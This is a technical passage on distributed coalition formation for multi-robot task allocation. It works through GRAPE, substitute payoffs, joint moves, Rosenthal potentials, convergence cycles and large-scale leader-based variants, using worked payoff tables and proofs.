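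In the running example with equal share, all four agents start idle. A lone agent earns nothing on B, so the first agent to move goes to A, and each of the others follows for the same reason. The stamps affect only the order in which the agents arrive, so the result is always (4,0), the worse of the two stable partitions.

GRAPE handles tasks that need a minimum number of agents by changing the payoffs that agents compare. Until such a task has enough agents, each agent there uses a substitute payoff instead of its real one. The substitute must be high enough that any agent prefers a task that still needs agents to any task that has enough, and it must not make payoffs rise as more agents join.

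Task B needs two agents. The most an agent could get elsewhere is 3, as the first agent on A, so a substitute payoff of 5 for the first two agents on B is high enough. From the third agent on, B's payoffs are the real shares.

| Agent to move | Payoff on A | Payoff on B | Choice | Partition, idle agents left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 (substitute) | B | (0,1) |
| Second | 3 | 5 (substitute) | B | (0,2) |
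| Third | 3 | 2.67 | A | (1,2) |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 2.67 | B | (1,3) |

The agents stop at (1,3), where the real total is 11. Jang and colleagues extend their bound on the loss to substitute payoffs. Here $\lambda$ is 6.5, so the bound guarantees at least 11/17.5, or 63 per cent, of the best total, and the agents actually reach 85 per cent.

The remaining loss comes from equal share, not from the missing crew. If the agents compare marginal contributions instead and B again has a substitute of 5 for its first two agents, the first two go to B. A third agent there would add nothing, so the other two go to A, which gives the best partition, (2,2). This example needs both the substitute and the marginal contributions because each removes only one cause of the loss.

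The remedy suits missions in which every task must be fully crewed. If B yielded a reward of only 1 with two or more agents, the best partition would be (4,0), but the substitute would still draw two agents to B and reduce the total reward from 7 to 6. The remedy also requires enough agents to fill every crew. If four agents face two tasks that need three agents each, they may settle with two on each task and receive no reward.

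### What a joint move adds to the protocol

A substitute payoff works only if the designer knows in advance which tasks need a crew and how large it must be. Joint moves need no such knowledge, because two agents on A can see for themselves that they would get 4 each on B. But they have to negotiate, which takes four steps:

1. **Find a partner.** One agent proposes a joint move to another and names a destination for each of them. With 100 agents and ten tasks, an agent that considers every partner has 99 × 99 = 9,801 alternatives, compared with nine for moving alone.
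2. **Compare gains.** In GRAPE, agents know only their own payoffs, so the partner has to calculate its own gain. If both must gain, a yes or no is enough. If only the sum must rise, the partner has to send a number, which a selfish agent could falsify.
3. **Lock the coalitions.** The two agents ask the members of every coalition that they would leave or join to stay put until the move is complete.
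4. **Move or abort.** If everyone agrees, both agents move and release the locks. If the partner refuses, a coalition is already locked or an answer does not arrive in time, both stay where they are and release any locks they hold.

Without the third step, two pairs can make the same mistake as the four agents who jumped together. At (4,0), agents 1 and 2 may agree to move to B while agents 3 and 4 do the same. Each pair expects 4 per agent. If both pairs move, all four agents are on B with 2 each, and the total is 8 instead of 13.

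Locking takes many messages. If the two agents leave different coalitions of ten for two others of ten, 38 other agents are involved. Each of them needs a request, an answer and a release, which makes 116 messages with the proposal and the reply. A single mover in GRAPE only broadcasts its new copy of the partition. Two pairs can also block each other if each has locked a coalition that the other needs. They avoid this if all agents lock tasks in the same fixed order, or if a blocked pair releases its locks and tries again after a random delay. An empty task has no members to hold a lock, so another agent has to keep track of it.

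GRAPE's copies offer a way to avoid locks. Two agents with the same copy could write both moves into it as a single change and add 1 to the counter. Both moves would then happen if their copy survives, and neither would if another copy replaces it. The agents would still have to find each other and compare gains. Jang and colleagues considered letting several agents move together to improve the result, but decided against it because the extra messages and calculations could make the method impractical for large teams.

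Related protocols exist for distributed constraint optimization, in which each agent chooses a value and the team's reward is the sum of many small rewards, each depending on a few agents' choices. The software library pyDCOP includes MGM-2 (Maheswaran, Pearce and Tambe, 2004) and describes it as "2-coordinated", meaning that agents can change their values in pairs. Researchers in this field call a solution k-optimal if no group of up to k agents can improve it. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, point out that k-optimality guarantees a fraction of the best total reward. There is no such guarantee for coalition rewards in general, as the task with a crew of three showed for pairs.

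Joint moves can also prevent the process from ending. In the earlier two-agent example that has no pairwise stable partition under equal share, the agents leave X together for Y, one returns to X, the other follows, and they are back at the start. This cannot happen if pairs judge moves by the team total, because the total rises with every move.

### Remembering past coalitions

One way to make the updates terminate is to stop players from returning to coalitions they have already tried. Saad, Han and colleagues (2010), in *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*, use this rule for drones and mobile base stations that collect data from scattered devices. The devices are players too and choose which agents should serve them. Each player records its past coalitions and values them at 0. A player moves if it strictly prefers another coalition. However,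 an agent that is the only one serving its group of devices never leaves them, even if it could earn more elsewhere.

If a player joins only coalitions it has never belonged to, every move creates a partition that has not occurred before. There are finitely many partitions, so the process must end. This gives little indication of how long it takes, because the number of partitions can be very large. In the largest simulations, with 5 agents and 25 devices, the 30 players have about $8.5\times10^{23}$ possible partitions.

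The proof works only if the record contains every coalition the player has belonged to. Saad and colleagues define the record this way, but in their algorithm a player adds a coalition only when the player itself leaves it. This difference matters in the run-and-chase game, where the chaser gets 1 in the pair and 0 alone, while the loner gets 1 alone and 0 in the pair. The chaser leaves its place alone to join the loner, and the loner then leaves the pair. The chaser has never left the pair and the loner has never left its place alone, so neither record contains the coalition its owner wants, and the chase never ends.

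With the full record, the chase ends after one move. When the chaser arrives, the loner has already been alone, so it values being alone at 0 and stays, though its real payoff would be higher if it left. Saad and colleagues prove that their final partitions are Nash stable, but only for preferences that include the record. No rule can reach a partition that is Nash stable by the real payoffs in this game, because none exists. In games that do have one, a record can still stop the process at a partition that is not Nash stable by the real payoffs.

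Saad, Han and colleagues (2010), in *Coalition Formation Games for Distributed Cooperation Among Roadside Units in Vehicular Networks*, combine a record with a veto on newcomers. Their players are roadside transmitters that sell data to passing cars. Transmitters in a coalition send different data, which the cars exchange when they meet. A transmitter may join a coalition only if none of its members loses, and it may always go back to working alone. Because of the veto, the final partition is at most individually stable in the sense used here, though the paper calls it Nash-stable. In simulations, cooperation raised the average payoff by 20.5 to 33.2 per cent compared with working alone.

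Old records can hold players back when conditions change. A drone that left a coalition because it had too many devices to serve may want to return after some of the devices have gone. Saad and colleagues therefore let the wireless players clear their records from time to time.

### Tests with up to 320 agents

GRAPE needs no record if payoffs are decreasing, and in simulations it made far fewer moves than its bound allows. Jang and colleagues ran 100 random missions for each combination of team size and number of tasks, with 80 to 320 agents and 5 to 20 tasks. In some runs every agent could contact every other directly, and in others the network was a tree, with just enough links to connect everyone.

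The number of moves per agent rose linearly with team size. The bound rises by 0.5 moves per agent for each additional agent, but in fully connected networks the measured increase was only about 0.0005, or about 0.12 moves per agent when the team grew from 80 to 320. More tasks led to fewer moves, probably because agents with more options interfere with each other less.

Tree networks needed more moves, because agents in the middle keep changing their plans while a copy from one end is still on its way. They also needed three to four rounds of passing copies per move, though this is far below the theoretical limit, since the average diameter was 36 for 80 agents and 92 for 320.

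Three further runs had 320 agents, five tasks and a radio range of 50 m. They ended after 1,355, 1,380 and 1,295 moves, about four per agent. The bound for 320 agents is 51,360 moves.

Jang and colleagues also changed missions after the agents had settled. Starting with 160 agents and 10 tasks, they added or removed up to half of the agents or tasks. The number of extra moves was of the same order as the number of agents. Removing agents caused little disruption because only a few others moved into their places, but removing tasks caused more because every agent on a removed task had to find a new one. In another test, up to 80 per cent of the agents were out of action in any given round, which hardly changed the number of moves but increased the number of rounds needed.

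All of these tests used decreasing payoffs, so they don't show how GRAPE behaves with other payoffs. They also counted rounds, not seconds or bytes, and a round takes longer if each message lists 320 agents.

A good starting partition can save moves. The documentation for space-simulator's *GRAPE*, a software version of the method, recommends starting from a partition based on distance when new tasks keep appearing. *Distributed Hedonic Coalition Formation for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Dutta, Ufimtsev and colleagues, 2021) starts by matching robots to tasks, then lets the robots change teams without waiting for one another. In most tests, this earned more than an existing method, by up to 23 per cent.

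### Ten thousand robots

In much larger teams, the copies become the main obstacle. *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) presents LN-GRAPE-S, a method that reduces the number of agents that keep copies in teams where many robots have the same abilities. Each group of robots with identical abilities chooses a leader at random, and only the leaders negotiate. The tests used ten abilities and gave each robot at most two, which allows 10 + 45 = 55 combinations, so at most 55 leaders represent 10,000 robots.

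In each round, a leader finds the task where its unassigned robots would add the most value and sends as many as the task still needs, or all it has left if that is fewer. It records this in its copy of the assignment, which lists the abilities assigned to each task instead of the location of every robot. The leaders then use GRAPE's counter and stamp to agree on one copy. A leader's gain equals the change in the team total, so the total is a potential function and the process must end.

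Pusalkar and Adams compared LN-GRAPE-S with two earlier methods. GRAPE-S extends GRAPE to robots with different abilities, and every robot keeps a copy of the partition. LeaderGRAPE-S divides the robots into groups by ability, and the members of each group negotiate among themselves. The table gives the average computing time and total data sent for 10,000 robots.

| Abilities per robot | Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
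|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 h 37 min, 2,400 MB | 14 min, 240 MB | 9 s, 0.21 MB |
| 1 | 5,000 | 39 h 23 min, 2,400 MB | 2 h 12 min, 240 MB | 4 h 19 min, 2.03 MB |
| 2 | 100 | 6 h 2 min, 3,341 MB | 57 min, 960 MB | 49 s, 0.58 MB |
| 2 | 1,000 | 43 h, 4,888 MB | 5 h 53 min, 960 MB | 1 h 54 min, 3.66 MB |
| 2 | 5,000 | 107 h 13 min, 5,706 MB | 8 h 44 min, 960 MB | 24 h 30 min, 6.50 MB |

Pusalkar and Adams report that LN-GRAPE-S was on average 29 times faster than GRAPE-S and sent 825 times less data. The speed-up was more than 1,000-fold for 10,000 robots with one ability each and 100 tasks, but only 1.4-fold for 1,000 robots with two abilities each and 500 tasks. The total of the average times for all 18 combinations they tested was about a seventh as long for LN-GRAPE-S as for GRAPE-S.

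With 5,000 tasks, LN-GRAPE-S is slower than LeaderGRAPE-S, and with two abilities per robot it takes almost three times as long. Each task then needs only about two robots, so leaders can no longer assign large batches at once.

LN-GRAPE-S earned the full value of all tasks in every combination except the one with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two abilities per robot. In that combination it averaged 89.5 per cent of the full value, and its worst run earned 63 per cent. Leaders in these runs sometimes sent robots to tasks that could use only one of their two abilities.

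The times and data totals come from simulations in which one computer ran the computations for every robot. Messages arrived instantly, and every robot could contact every other. Small differences in time also mean little because the three methods ran on different computers.

The data totals are probably too low for a real network. In the tests with one ability per robot, GRAPE-S sent exactly 24 MB for 1,000 robots and 2,400 MB for 10,000. The total grew with the square of the number of robots, although Pusalkar and Adams calculate that it should grow with the cube. If GRAPE-S keeps one move per round, putting 1,000 idle robots to work takes at least 1,000 rounds. If every robot also broadcasts in every round, 24 MB allows only 24 bytes for each of the million broadcasts. This is too little to list which coalition each of the 1,000 robots is in, so the simulation seems to have counted only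 some of the messages. LN-GRAPE-S would still send much less, since so few robots negotiate, but the factor of 825 may not hold for real robots.

Pusalkar (2026), in *Scalable Coalition Formation for Extremely Large Collectives*, plans to test the method on a realistic distributed system and then let leaders reassign robots when tasks change or robots fail. A leader's failure is a particular risk because all robots with its combination of abilities depend on it.

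### When some agents cannot hear each other

GRAPE tolerates missing links as long as messages can still reach everyone through other agents, because each message carries the whole partition. If agents know only the choices of those they hear directly, a stable partition may not exist. Suppose three agents choose between tasks X and Y by marginal contribution, where X is worth 2, Y is worth 1, and one agent is enough to earn a task's whole value. Agent 1 hears agent 2, agent 2 hears agent 3, and agent 3 hears agent 1. Each agent prefers X unless the agent it hears is there, and then it prefers Y. All three therefore want a different task from the agent they hear, which is impossible with two tasks. GRAPE would settle on the same ring because each agent would pass on what it had heard.

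Collins, Hill and Brown (2026), in *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games*, calculate which communication links agents need in games of this kind, where one agent per task is enough. They start from a full-information equilibrium in which every agent would do strictly worse by switching tasks. An agent then needs to hear from another only if it could take the other's task itself and that task is worth more than its own.

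For example, suppose three agents can each take any of three tasks worth 10, 6 and 3. The agent on the task worth 10 doesn't need to hear from the others. The agent on the task worth 6 has to hear from the first, and the agent on the task worth 3 has to hear from both, so three of the six possible one-way links are enough. With these links, the chosen assignment is the only equilibrium, so the worst case is no worse than with full information. If any of these links is missing, the assignment is no longer an equilibrium.

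The result holds only if agents can avoid doubling up and no agent has two options of equal value. Someone must also calculate the equilibrium in advance, and a planner who can do that could tell each agent where to go. The list of links is more useful for deciding which connections to protect or repair first.

Mendoza, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints*, study package delivery with up to 100 drones based at several hubs. Each hub sees only the deliveries in its area and the choices of some other hubs. The drones take turns choosing the delivery where, based on this limited information, they add the most to the expected number of successes.

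Suppose one drone is attempting a delivery with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a second drone would have a 60 per cent chance of completing the same delivery. If the second drone joins, the chance of success rises from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain of 0.3. A delivery that nobody has chosen and that the second drone would complete with a 40 per cent chance adds 0.4, so it chooses that one. If it has no information about the first drone's choice, it values the first delivery at 0.6 and chooses that instead, and the expected number of successes is 0.8 rather than 0.9. Despite such duplication, the method completed at least about as many deliveries as three other methods and needed less computing time, even when few hubs exchanged information.

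If the network breaks into separate parts, GRAPE keeps running in each part, and the agents there assume that agents elsewhere have not changed coalitions. When the parts reconnect, the copy of the partition with more changes replaces the other. One part may then have to abandon work it has begun.

*CC-OPI* (2026), a method for drone swarms, guarantees only that the process ends and that two failures cannot occur, since no method can guarantee the best assignment while the swarm stays divided. In a "coordination deadlock", a drone keeps pursuing a task because it has not yet received the message that another drone has completed it. In a "reassignment livelock", drones pass the same task back and forth without end, much like the four agents that jump between X and Y. To prevent livelock, a drone locks its task once it is close enough. If it can still meet the deadline at that moment, exactly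 one drone completes the task on time.

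## What the proofs need from rewards that depend only on coalition size

Several guarantees for agents that move one at a time assume that an agent's payoff depends on how many agents share its task, not on who they are. Each proof uses this assumption at one step, along with other conditions. A designer who knows that step can tell which guarantees still hold when the agents or the rewards do not fit the assumption.

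### Rosenthal's potential

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists in every game where players choose from a common set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the reward from each resource depends only on how many players use it. A simple case is a game in which each agent chooses one task.

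The proof builds a potential function. For each task, list the payoffs $p_j(1), p_j(2), \dots$ in a column and add up the entries as far as the present number of agents:

$$\Phi(P)=\sum_j\sum_{k=1}^{k_j}p_j(k).$$

When an agent moves from task $j$ to task $l$, it removes its old reward, $p_j(k_j)$, from column $j$ and adds its new reward, $p_l(k_l+1)$, to column $l$. The potential therefore changes by exactly the agent's gain. There are finitely many partitions, so improving moves must end, and they can end only at a Nash stable partition.

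The assumption that rewards depend only on coalition size is needed when $p_j(k_j)$ drops out. This same last entry drops out whichever agent leaves, which is correct only if every agent on the task was receiving that amount.

The running example has these potentials under equal share.

| Partition (on A, on B) | Column for A | Column for B | Potential | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.75 | – | 9.25 | 7 |
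| (3,1) | 3 + 2.5 + 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 6 |
| (2,2) | 3 + 2.5 | 0 + 4 | 9.5 | 13 |
| (1,3) | 3 | 0 + 4 + 2.67 | 9.67 | 11 |
| (0,4) | – | 0 + 4 + 2.67 + 2 | 8.67 | 8 |

The potential is highest at (1,3), while the best partition is (2,2). The partition (4,0) is a lower local maximum, since any single move from it reduces the potential. These three partitions illustrate a warning in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), on forming groups of participants in a machine-learning system, that stability, the highest potential and the best total are distinct.

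The stable partition with the highest potential can even have a lower total reward than another stable partition. *Strong Nash Equilibria and the Potential Maximizer* (van Megen, Facchini and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with three agents and two tasks. Each agent gets 4, 0 or 5 on the first task and 4, 2 or 0 on the second, depending on whether one, two or three agents are on that task. If all three choose the first task, each gets 5, for a total reward of 15, and the potential is 9. If one agent chooses the first task and two choose the second, the total reward is 8 but the potential is 10.

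Under marginal contribution, the entries in a column are the successive increases in the task's reward, so they add up to $w_j(k_j)$. The potential is then the team total.

Rosenthal's argument doesn't require decreasing payoffs, so it still works for Task B, whose column rises from 0 to 4 before it falls. It also works for any order of moves. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games*, credit Ieong and colleagues with a limit on the number of moves. With 100 agents and 10 tasks, there are 1,000 possible payoffs. If we replace each with its rank, from 1 to 1,000, agents make the same comparisons and so the same moves. The potential of the ranks is a sum of 100 numbers no larger than 1,000, and each move raises it by at least 1. The agents therefore settle after at most 100,000 moves, or $n^2m$ for $n$ agents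 and $m$ tasks.

### Personal costs and personal factors

Agents can differ in their personal costs. If agent $i$ pays a cost $c_{ij}$ on task $j$, for instance for travel, its payoff is $p_j(k)-c_{ij}$. The new potential is Rosenthal's potential minus the total cost of all agents on their current tasks. When one agent moves, the columns change as before and the total cost changes by the difference between the mover's old and new costs, so the new potential changes by exactly the mover's gain. Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, notes that this also holds whether payoffs rise or fall with coalition size.

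A personal multiplicative factor also fits. If a robot gets 80 per cent of what others get on a task, and all payoffs are positive, taking logarithms turns the factor into an added constant without changing which of two payoffs is larger. A factor and a cost together may not fit, as an example below shows.

The proof fails when agents have different weights, because a heavy agent's departure removes more than one entry from a column. Milchtaich constructs a game with eight agents of unequal weight and five tasks that has no Nash stable partition, even though the effect of crowding on a task depends only on the total weight there.

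Payoffs that depend only on coalition size do not guarantee a stable partition. The run-and-chase game has such payoffs, yet none of its partitions is stable. Having company raises the chaser's payoff by 1 and lowers the loner's by 1, so no single column of payoffs can represent both agents, even with a constant added for each. The game also has no potential. Every step of the chase benefits the mover, so a potential would have to rise at each step and still be back at its starting value when the agents return to their first arrangement.

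### Decreasing payoffs that differ between agents

The chase requires an agent that gains from having others in its coalition. If every agent's payoff decreases as its coalition grows, a Nash stable partition exists, even when some agents mind crowding far more than others. Milchtaich (1996) proved this in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* and gave feeding animals as an application. He cites a 1979 experiment in which six sticklebacks, fed from both ends of a tank, divided themselves between the ends, on average, in proportion to the food supplied at each.

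Jang and colleagues use essentially the same argument for GRAPE. It adds the agents one at a time:

1. Suppose that the agents already present are in a stable partition. Call the number of agents on each task its base count.
2. A new agent joins the task that pays it most. That task, X, now has one agent above its base count.
3. Agents on other tasks stay where they are, because their own tasks have not changed and X has only become more crowded. Only an agent on X may want to leave.
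4. If one does leave, it goes to its best alternative, Y. X is back at its base count, so the agents still there are content. Y now has the surplus agent, and an agent there may leave in turn.
5. No agent moves twice. When an agent chose its task, that task had one agent above its base count, and the agent would have been at least one above the base count anywhere else. Its own task never gets more crowded than that afterwards, and its alternatives never get less crowded.

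The $n$th agent therefore causes at most $n$ moves, including its own. Summing from 1 to $n$ gives the bound of $n(n+1)/2$ moves. Milchtaich obtained the same count 21 years before GRAPE.

The fourth step uses the assumption that payoffs depend only on coalition size. After one agent joins X and another leaves, the remaining members are as content as before only because the size is unchanged. If they cared who their companions were, the replacement could make another member leave, and the surplus would no longer be the only disturbance. The third and fifth steps use the assumption that payoffs decrease with size, since they require that a task never become more attractive as more agents join it.

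### Orders of moves that the bound does not cover

The bound of $n(n+1)/2$ is for a schedule in which each new agent waits until the earlier ones have settled. GRAPE instead lets all agents move from the start and uses random stamps to decide whose move survives. Jang and colleagues still apply the bound to GRAPE, arguing that agents can save moves by skipping the intermediate stable partitions.

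Skipping them can also increase the number of moves without limit. The table gives payoffs that fit an example by Milchtaich. The first number is an agent's payoff when it is alone on the task, and the second is its payoff with one other agent.

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | cannot use it | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 2 | 4, 1 | cannot use it | 3, 2 |
| Agent 3 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 | cannot use it |

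All payoffs are decreasing. If agent 1 starts on Y and agents 2 and 3 start on X, the following moves lead back to the start. In each move, the agent takes its best option.

| Agent that moves | Move | Its payoff | Agents on X | Agents on Y | Agents on Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y to Z | 3 → 4 | 2, 3 | – | 1 |
| 2 | X to Z | 1 → 2 | 3 | – | 1, 2 |
| 3 | X to Y | 3 → 4 | – | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | Z to Y | 1 → 2 | – | 1, 3 | 2 |
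| 2 | Z to X | 3 → 4 | 2 | 1, 3 | – |
| 3 | Y to X | 1 → 2 | 2, 3 | 1 | – |

A factor and a cost together can produce such payoffs. Suppose each agent's equal share is 6 if it works alone and 4 if it works with a partner. An agent that earns 1.5 times the share on a distant task and has a travel cost of 5 gets 4 alone or 1 with a partner. An agent that earns half the share on a nearby task gets 3 or 2. On Z, a second agent lowers agent 1's payoff by 3 and agent 2's by 1, so Rosenthal's potential with personal constants does not apply.

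The game has two stable partitions, one in which every agent gets 4 and one in which every agent gets 3. At each point in the cycle, a second agent also wants to move, and its move would lead directly to one of these partitions. In a fully connected network, GRAPE's stamps make the two agents equally likely to move, so the process ends in each round with probability one half. The bound for three agents is six moves, and one run in 64 exceeds it.

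This cycle needs a particular starting partition. If all three agents start idle, as in GRAPE, each goes to its favourite task and stays. But adding three agents and two tasks, S and T, can lead them into the cycle from an idle start. Payoffs not listed are 0.

| | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Agent 4 | On S, 4 alone or with one other agent and 1 with two others; on Z, 3 alone |
| Agent 5 | On S, 3 alone and 1 with company; on T, 2 |
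| Agent 6 | On S, 2 whatever the company |

The agents can then move as follows:

1. Agent 5 goes to S, and agent 6 joins it.
2. Agent 4 would be the third on S, so it goes to Z.
3. Agent 1 finds Z occupied and goes to Y. Agent 2 goes to X. Agent 3 finds Y occupied and joins agent 2.
4. Agent 5 leaves the crowded S for T.
5. Agent 4 now leaves Z for S, where it gets 4 instead of 3.

After these eight moves, Z is empty and the first three agents are in the positions where the cycle begins. Each mover took its best option. So even when the agents start idle, no limit on the number of moves holds for every order of moves.

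Jang and colleagues also apply the bound to random starting partitions, releasing the agents one at a time from fixed positions. When an agent leaves its position, another may fill the gap and create a new one elsewhere. Their argument considers only the first agent to fill a gap, while Milchtaich follows the gap from task to task. He proves that some sequence of at most $m\,n(n+1)/2$ best replies leads from any partition to a stable one, where $m$ is the number of tasks. For 100 agents and 10 tasks that is 50,500 moves, again for one suitable order of moves.

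Because such a route always exists, agents that move in random order will, with probability one, eventually follow one and settle. How long this takes is less clear. Ackermann and Röglin study larger versions of the three-agent game, in which agents and tasks form a ring and each agent chooses between two neighbouring tasks. In the starting partitions they consider, one task has two agents and another has none. The positions of the crowded task and the empty task shift at random around the ring until they meet.

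With 100 agents, half of them on the clockwise side of their choice, this takes 2,500 moves on average, and about one run in ten exceeds the bound of 5,050. On rings, the expected number of moves grows only with the square of the number of agents. For general games, Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that no polynomial bound holds, and their simulations support the conjecture.

In some cases, agents can move in any order without cycling. One is when agents differ only by a personal cost per task, as shown above. Another is when there are only two options, counting idleness as one. If a cycle existed, some agent's move would bring the second option to its largest size. That agent would never move back, because the second option would never be more crowded, or the first emptier, than right after that move. But a cycle would require the agent to return, so none exists.

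All of GRAPE's published simulations gave each agent an equal share of the task reward minus its travel cost. Payoffs of this form have a potential function, so no run could have cycled. The low numbers of moves are good evidence of fast convergence for these payoffs, but not for agents that react differently to crowding.

### When every stable partition is a best one

Under marginal contribution, a best partition is always stable, but worse ones may be stable too. If the agents are also identical, every agent can take every task, and each task's reward has diminishing returns, then only best partitions are stable. Diminishing returns mean that the contribution of the $k$th agent on task $j$, $c_j(k)=w_j(k)-w_j(k-1)$, never rises with $k$.

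Let $k_j$ be the head counts in a stable partition and $k_j^*$ those in a best partition. If they differ, some task $l$ has more agents in the best partition and some task $j$ has fewer. Start from the best partition and move one agent from $l$ to $j$:

1. The team loses $c_l(k_l^*)$. Since $k_l^*\ge k_l+1$, diminishing returns make this at most $c_l(k_l+1)$.
2. The team gains $c_j(k_j^*+1)$. Since $k_j^*+1\le k_j$, this is at least $c_j(k_j)$.
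3. In the stable partition, no agent on $j$ gains by moving to $l$, so $c_j(k_j)\ge c_l(k_l+1)$.

The gain is therefore at least as large as the loss, so the total does not fall. Each such exchange brings the head counts closer to those of the stable partition. Repeating the exchange turns an optimal partition into the stable one without lowering the total, so the stable partition is also optimal.

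The proof uses the assumption that rewards depend only on coalition size when it moves "one agent" from $l$ to $j$ without specifying which one. Stability limits what the agents now on $j$ could add to $l$. If agents had different abilities, the best partition might put other agents on $l$, and stability does not limit what those agents could add.

Van Megen and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the potential. They prove that when identical agents have decreasing payoffs and the same tasks to choose from, every Nash stable partition has the highest potential. One of their examples has three tasks and four agents. If its payoffs are marginal contributions, the rewards are as follows.

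| Task | Contributions of the first to fourth agent | Rewards for one to four agents |
|---|---|---|
| F | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| G | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5, 7, 8, 8 |
| H | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |

The four largest contributions are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the best total is 14. Because F and G each have a contribution of 2, there are two stable patterns with this total, one with three agents on F and one on G, and the other with two agents on each.

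Identical agents with decreasing payoffs also settle quickly if they all start idle. Each agent that joins a task takes the highest payoff available, and the payoffs left for later agents are no higher. No agent ever wants to leave a task it has joined, so 100 agents settle after at most 100 moves, whatever order they move in.

Equal share satisfies the condition on payoffs in the ten-agent game with one large task, but its potential differs from the team total. With all ten agents on the large task, the potential is 10 + 5 + 3.33 + ... + 1, or about 29.3. The partition with the highest team total has a potential of 19. Every stable partition maximizes the potential, but the team earns only 10 or 11 out of a possible 19.

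Each of the other conditions also matters. Task B violates diminishing returns, which is why (4,0) stays stable in the running example. The example with two agents whose travel costs are 1 and 4 has diminishing returns but a stable total of 12 instead of 18.

Limits on who can take which task also cause losses. Van Megen and colleagues describe five agents, of whom three can choose F or H and two can choose G or H. If the payoffs are again marginal contributions, they are 4, 2 and 1 on F, 3 and 2 on G, and 2 and 1 on H. With three agents on F and one each on G and H, the total is 12 and nobody gains by moving. The total would be 13 if the agent on H moved to G and an agent from F took its place. The argument above requires moving an agent directly from F to G, but no agent can choose both.

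When agents have different abilities but returns still diminish, rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution guarantees at least half of the best total. Augustine and colleagues prove that agents get close to that guarantee quickly if the agent with the most to gain always moves next. Under this rule, a team of 100 has at least 49.5 per cent of the best total after 231 moves, whatever partition it starts from.

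### Only exchanges can benefit a whole group

Decreasing payoffs also limit what a group of agents can achieve together. Suppose that a partition is Nash stable and that several agents change tasks at once, each of them for a strictly higher payoff. Then every task has as many agents afterwards as before. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, give the short proof:

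1. Suppose that some task $l$ ends up with more than its present $k_l$ agents. At least one agent must have moved there.
2. That agent now shares $l$ with enough others to make at least $k_l+1$ in all. Since payoffs are decreasing, it gets at most what it would get by moving to $l$ alone.
3. The partition was Nash stable, so that is no more than the agent had before. This contradicts the assumption that every mover gains.
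4. No task grows, and the number of agents is fixed, so no task shrinks.

The second step relies on payoffs that depend only on coalition size. After the joint move, the other agents on $l$ may be entirely different from those there before, and the comparison with a move made alone is valid only if their identities don't affect the payoff.

The movers must therefore exchange places, either in pairs or in longer loops where each takes the place of the next. If all agents have the same payoff function, an exchange only redistributes payoffs, so the agent with the highest payoff in the loop cannot gain. A Nash stable partition is then a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of agents can move so that all of them gain. Van Megen and colleagues proved this in 1996, and Holzman and Law-Yone made the same observation in 1997 for congestion games in which each player uses one resource.

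If agents have different payoffs, an exchange can benefit everyone in it. In the three-agent game above, each agent gets 3 when agent 1 is on Y, agent 2 on Z and agent 3 on X. If all three move to their favourite tasks at once, each gets 4. No two agents can both gain by moving without the third, so the partition is pairwise stable if a pair's move must benefit both agents.

The result explains why, when payoffs are decreasing and both agents must gain, the pairwise test needs to check only swaps. It also makes it practical to test groups of every size. Hoefer and Skopalik do this with a matching algorithm, but the same answer comes from drawing an arrow from one agent to another on a different task whenever the first would be better off in the second's place. A group can gain exactly when some of the arrows form a loop. With 100 agents there are at most 9,900 arrows.

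Agents can carry out such exchanges until none remain. An exchange affects nobody outside it, because all head counts stay the same, and it leaves the partition Nash stable. With 10 tasks and fixed head counts, an agent's payoff can take at most 10 values, so it can rise at most nine times. Every exchange raises at least two payoffs, so 100 agents finish after at most 450 exchanges. No group of agents can then change tasks in a way that benefits all its members. Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997, *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*) proved that such a partition always exists under these conditions, and that if any of them fails, even a Nash stable partition may not exist.

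The theorem requires every member of a deviating group to gain. Van Megen and colleagues give an example with three agents in which no partition is safe from groups that deviate whenever one member gains and no other member loses. Each agent gets 4, 2 or 0 on one task and 3, 2 or 1 on the other, depending on whether one, two or three agents are there. In every partition that is stable in the theorem's sense, two agents share a task and get 2 each. If they agree that one of them leaves, the one that leaves still gets 2 on the other task, and the one that stays gets 3 or 4. The third agent's reward falls to 2 because it now shares its task, and the two agents sharing that task can make the same agreement.

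A partition that no group can gain by leaving can also have a total reward far below the best possible. In the ten-agent game, when the large task is worth 10.01, no group can gain by leaving that task under equal share, but the best partition has almost twice the total reward.

### Is the problem easy for a planner anyway?

As the introduction showed, a planner needs only head counts when agents are identical and rewards depend only on coalition size. Ten agents can be assigned to three tasks in $3^{10}=59{,}049$ ways, but these give only $\binom{12}{2}=66$ patterns of head counts. For 100 agents and 10 tasks, the task-by-task calculation takes on the order of 100,000 steps. With diminishing returns, the planner can instead assign each agent in turn to the task where it adds the most reward, which takes about 1,000 comparisons.

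The planner can also calculate which partitions the agents could stop at. When identical agents have decreasing payoffs, the stable partitions are those that use the $n$ largest entries in the columns, with ties broken arbitrarily. Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad (2011), in *A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games*, give a formula for all of these partitions without using the potential function.

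The theorem that guarantees a best partition thus covers only problems that a planner could solve quickly. Distributed updates help with these problems by removing the need for a planner, not by saving computation.

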